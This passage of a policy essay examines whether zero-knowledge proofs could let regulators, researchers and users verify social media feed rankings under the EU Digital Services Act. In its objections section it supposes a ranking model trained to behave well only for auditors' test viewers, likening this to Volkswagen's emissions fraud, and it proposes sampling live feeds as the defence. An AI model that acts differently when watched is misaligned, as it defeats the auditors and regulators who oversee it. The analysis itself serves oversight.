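No provision requires an auditor to accept a proof. Evidence has to be relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's professional judgment, reliable, so the audit firm would need people who can read a circuit and tell whether it matches the declared rule. The regulation allows the firm to subcontract this expertise. Better evidence wouldn't raise the standard that the auditor applies, because the criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. A platform could therefore pass by proving that it meets an undemanding benchmark.

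### Inspectors, researchers and everyone else

Regulators can demand far more than a proof would give them. Under Article 40, the Commission or the regulator in a platform's home country can require the platform to provide data and explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Article 69 lets Commission officials enter the company's premises, copy records and ask for explanations on the spot. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, require the company to keep documents, and appoint outside experts.

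An inspector with the weights and the inputs can rerun the ranking, which takes far less computing than a proof. A zero-knowledge proof is pointless here because the inspector is entitled to see what it would hide. But the inspector still needs evidence that the model provided is the one that ran last month. In January 2025, the European Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender, ordered it to preserve records of algorithm changes throughout the year, and sought access to its commercial data interfaces (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). X had until 15 February to hand over the documents, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*.

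Such an order depends on the company keeping the right files. The maximum fine for giving the Commission misleading information is 1% of turnover, compared with 6% for breaking the main rules, so a platform hiding a serious breach might risk the smaller fine. If it had published a 32-byte commitment to each model when the model went live, along with receipts for the feeds, it would find it much harder to pass off a substitute. The commitments and receipts provide most of this benefit without a zero-knowledge proof.

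Approved researchers are in a weaker position, because the platform can object that the data they request to study risks to society would expose trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. A proved audit function could be that other way. The researcher would write the calculation, and the platform would run it on the committed model and return the totals with a proof. But platforms might offer this whenever someone asked for raw data, and researchers often find problems by looking through data without knowing what they are looking for, which an audit function doesn't let them do.

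Users, authors and regulators outside the EU have the best case for zero-knowledge proofs. They can't enter X's offices, and the audit report they read may leave out confidential parts. X could give its weights to every regulator that asked, but each copy would add a risk of disclosure. The decision that fined X, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), carries an instruction to encrypt it and share it only with people who need to know. By January 2026 it was on the US House Judiciary Committee's website. This shows how a confidential file can become public once several parties in different countries have it, though it isn't evidence that the Commission leaks, since X also had a copy.

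### What the EU has acted on so far

The fine on X of December 2025 was €120 million, and it was the first decision under the DSA that a company had broken the rules. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* gives the three grounds, none of which concerned the ranking of posts:

- The design of the blue checkmark misled users. X sold "verified" status without meaningfully checking who the buyer was, and a proof of correct ranking would have changed nothing.
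- The public repository of advertisements wasn't transparent enough. Signed receipts could help here, because users' apps could check that each advertisement they had shown was in the repository.
- X didn't give researchers proper access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, its application procedures were full of obstacles. The remedy for that is to grant access.

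In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the last two. X promised a better advertising repository, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and an external audit of the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also records that the board of national regulators had judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. Regulators thus disagreed about how much checking was enough even for these fairly simple duties. The Commission clarified several points and gave X six months.

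A separate investigation does concern X's recommender. It began in December 2023, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover the switch to a Grok-based system, according to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the recommender's risks, which is different from whether the feed follows its published formula.

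The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok show how different those questions can be. On 6 November 2026, it objected that TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission alleges that TikTok breached Article 34 by assessing risks inadequately and Article 35 by failing to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

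A feed that maximizes predicted engagement could produce those sequences while working as declared. TikTok could then attach a valid proof to every video, and the proofs would support the Commission's case by showing that the harmful sequences came from the design and not from a fault.

Meta's case is similar. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. The alleged failure is that Meta did not act on a risk it had already identified. TikTok and Meta can still contest these findings.

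### Proposals for provable decisions

The idea of using zero-knowledge proofs for public accountability is older than the DSA. Computer scientist Joshua Kroll set it out in his Princeton dissertation, *Accountable Algorithms* (2015). His examples include choosing which taxpayers to audit and which air travellers to search. An agency can't publish its rule for either, because people would evade it, but everyone affected wants to know that the agency applied the same rule to them as to everyone else.

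Under Kroll's approach, the agency commits to its rule before making any decisions. For each person, it then commits to the data it used and proves that the hidden rule, applied to that data, gave the announced result. If the rule includes a random choice, the agency must fix the source of randomness so it can't keep drawing until it likes the outcome. The person checks the proof. The proofs show that the agency followed one rule fixed in advance, a goal Kroll calls procedural regularity. To judge whether the rule was acceptable, a court or other oversight body can later order the agency to reveal it.

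This division of labour works better for a tax authority than for a social media feed, because a judge can read a rule that selects tax returns with unusually large deductions. If a judge ordered X to reveal its ranking model, the judge would receive an enormous list of numbers and would need audit functions to learn anything from it.

Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar proposal for X on 15 December 2025, ten days after the fine. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media* quotes their posts. Crapis argued that a platform for free speech should disclose its "algorithm optimization targets" in a form that users can understand and adjust. Buterin went further and asked for three things:

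- **A zero-knowledge proof of every decision the algorithm makes.** This is the expensive part. Proving a random sample of committed feeds would deter widespread cheating for much less, though it could miss a boost aimed at a few hundred people.
- **Timestamps on a blockchain for posts, likes and reposts.** Buterin's aim is to stop the server from censoring posts or lying about when they appeared. A timestamp would prove that Dora, the local reporter in the earlier example, had posted by nine o'clock. It would not prove that the feed considered her post, which takes a proof that the list of candidates was complete. A transparency log with independent observers could provide the same timestamps without a blockchain.
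- **The full code, after one to two years.** The delay would make the code less useful to spammers. If X published a hash of the code at the start, anyone could later confirm that it had released the same version. But evidence of a boost before an election would arrive long after the vote, and code without the learned weights would still not explain the predictions.

X has since published its action weights, which provides much of the disclosure that Crapis wanted. But it hasn't published proofs that the live service uses those weights, so outsiders still have to trust X on that.

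A third proposal, from software engineering, is ZKMLOps, which Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. It is a framework for building proofs into a company's process for preparing data and for training, releasing and monitoring models. It keeps the definition of an audit separate from the proof system, so the company can switch to a faster prover without redesigning the audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply it to financial risk auditing and conclude that it is viable for a range of models, especially when the proof isn't needed immediately, which is the case for a yearly audit.

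Their earlier survey, however, found that most research on proofs for machine learning concerns inference. Data preparation and training, where a platform can plant an undeclared preference, remain underexplored. The survey also lists five properties a proof system needs for this work: no conversation between prover and verifier, no trusted setup, a standard way of representing computations, short proofs that are quick to check, and resistance to quantum computers. The KZG commitments behind the Twitter demonstration require a trusted setup and are not resistant to quantum computers.

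None of these proposals came from an audit firm or a regulator, and there is little on the market for either to buy. The September 2026 review *Beyond Training* covers four vendors, none of which sold proofs of inference, and puts the method in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research. That estimate seems too pessimistic for the proofs themselves, given how fast the newest GPU provers are. It is more plausible for the other things an audit needs, such as reviewed circuits, logs, receipts and trained auditors. The review's ratings are one author's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

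### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that proving which software ran doesn't show that it behaves the same way outside a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a reason for stronger verification. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that it was identical in both places would have been valid despite the fraud. A ranking model could similarly be trained to behave well for an auditor's artificial viewers.

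To keep a model from behaving differently under test, auditors could sample committed live feeds instead of testing in the laboratory, so that nothing distinguishes the feeds that will be checked. A company could still advertise its feed as "mathematically proven" when it had proved only the arithmetic. Auditors could make such claims less misleading by printing, next to their conclusion, the exact statement proved and the parts of the service it doesn't cover. Today's audits can also give false assurance, since a positive conclusion may rest on documents that the platform wrote.

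Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2024, at least for samples, but computing is only part of the cost. Engineers also have to write and review the circuits, keep old models and inputs, and repeat some of this work whenever the design changes. Meta can bear these fixed costs more easily than a small competitor can, which is a good reason to limit any requirement to the very large platforms. Requiring a finished circuit before every change would also delay a filter against a new scam, so the law should let platforms provide the proof afterwards.

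The most serious worry is that regulators would spend their time on formal compliance while people came to harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photos of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it already has. No proof about Grok's weights or X's scoring rule would have protected those children, and the officials who might review circuits are also needed for cases like this one.

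Requiring platforms to prove their objectives could make feeds worse, because platforms might choose cruder objectives that are easier to prove. It is easy to put a weighted sum of predicted clicks in a circuit, but difficult to include a step that adds variety or a judgment about whether a video left someone feeling worse.

Kroll argued that laws are often ambiguous on purpose, because lawmakers can't agree on an exact rule or foresee every case, so courts and regulators have to settle disputes afterwards. Proofs can provide reliable facts for that process, but they don't replace it. For example, a study of rabbit holes is more useful if the researchers know they tested the same system that teenagers use.

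Proofs can cover a safeguard as well as an engagement formula. Suppose the Commission ordered TikTok to show no more than two videos about sadness or isolation in any 20. A circuit could count the topic labels in a feed with far less computation than the model's predictions require. The labels would come from a classifier, and people would have to measure its errors. But the regulator, not the platform, would have chosen the statement to be proved.
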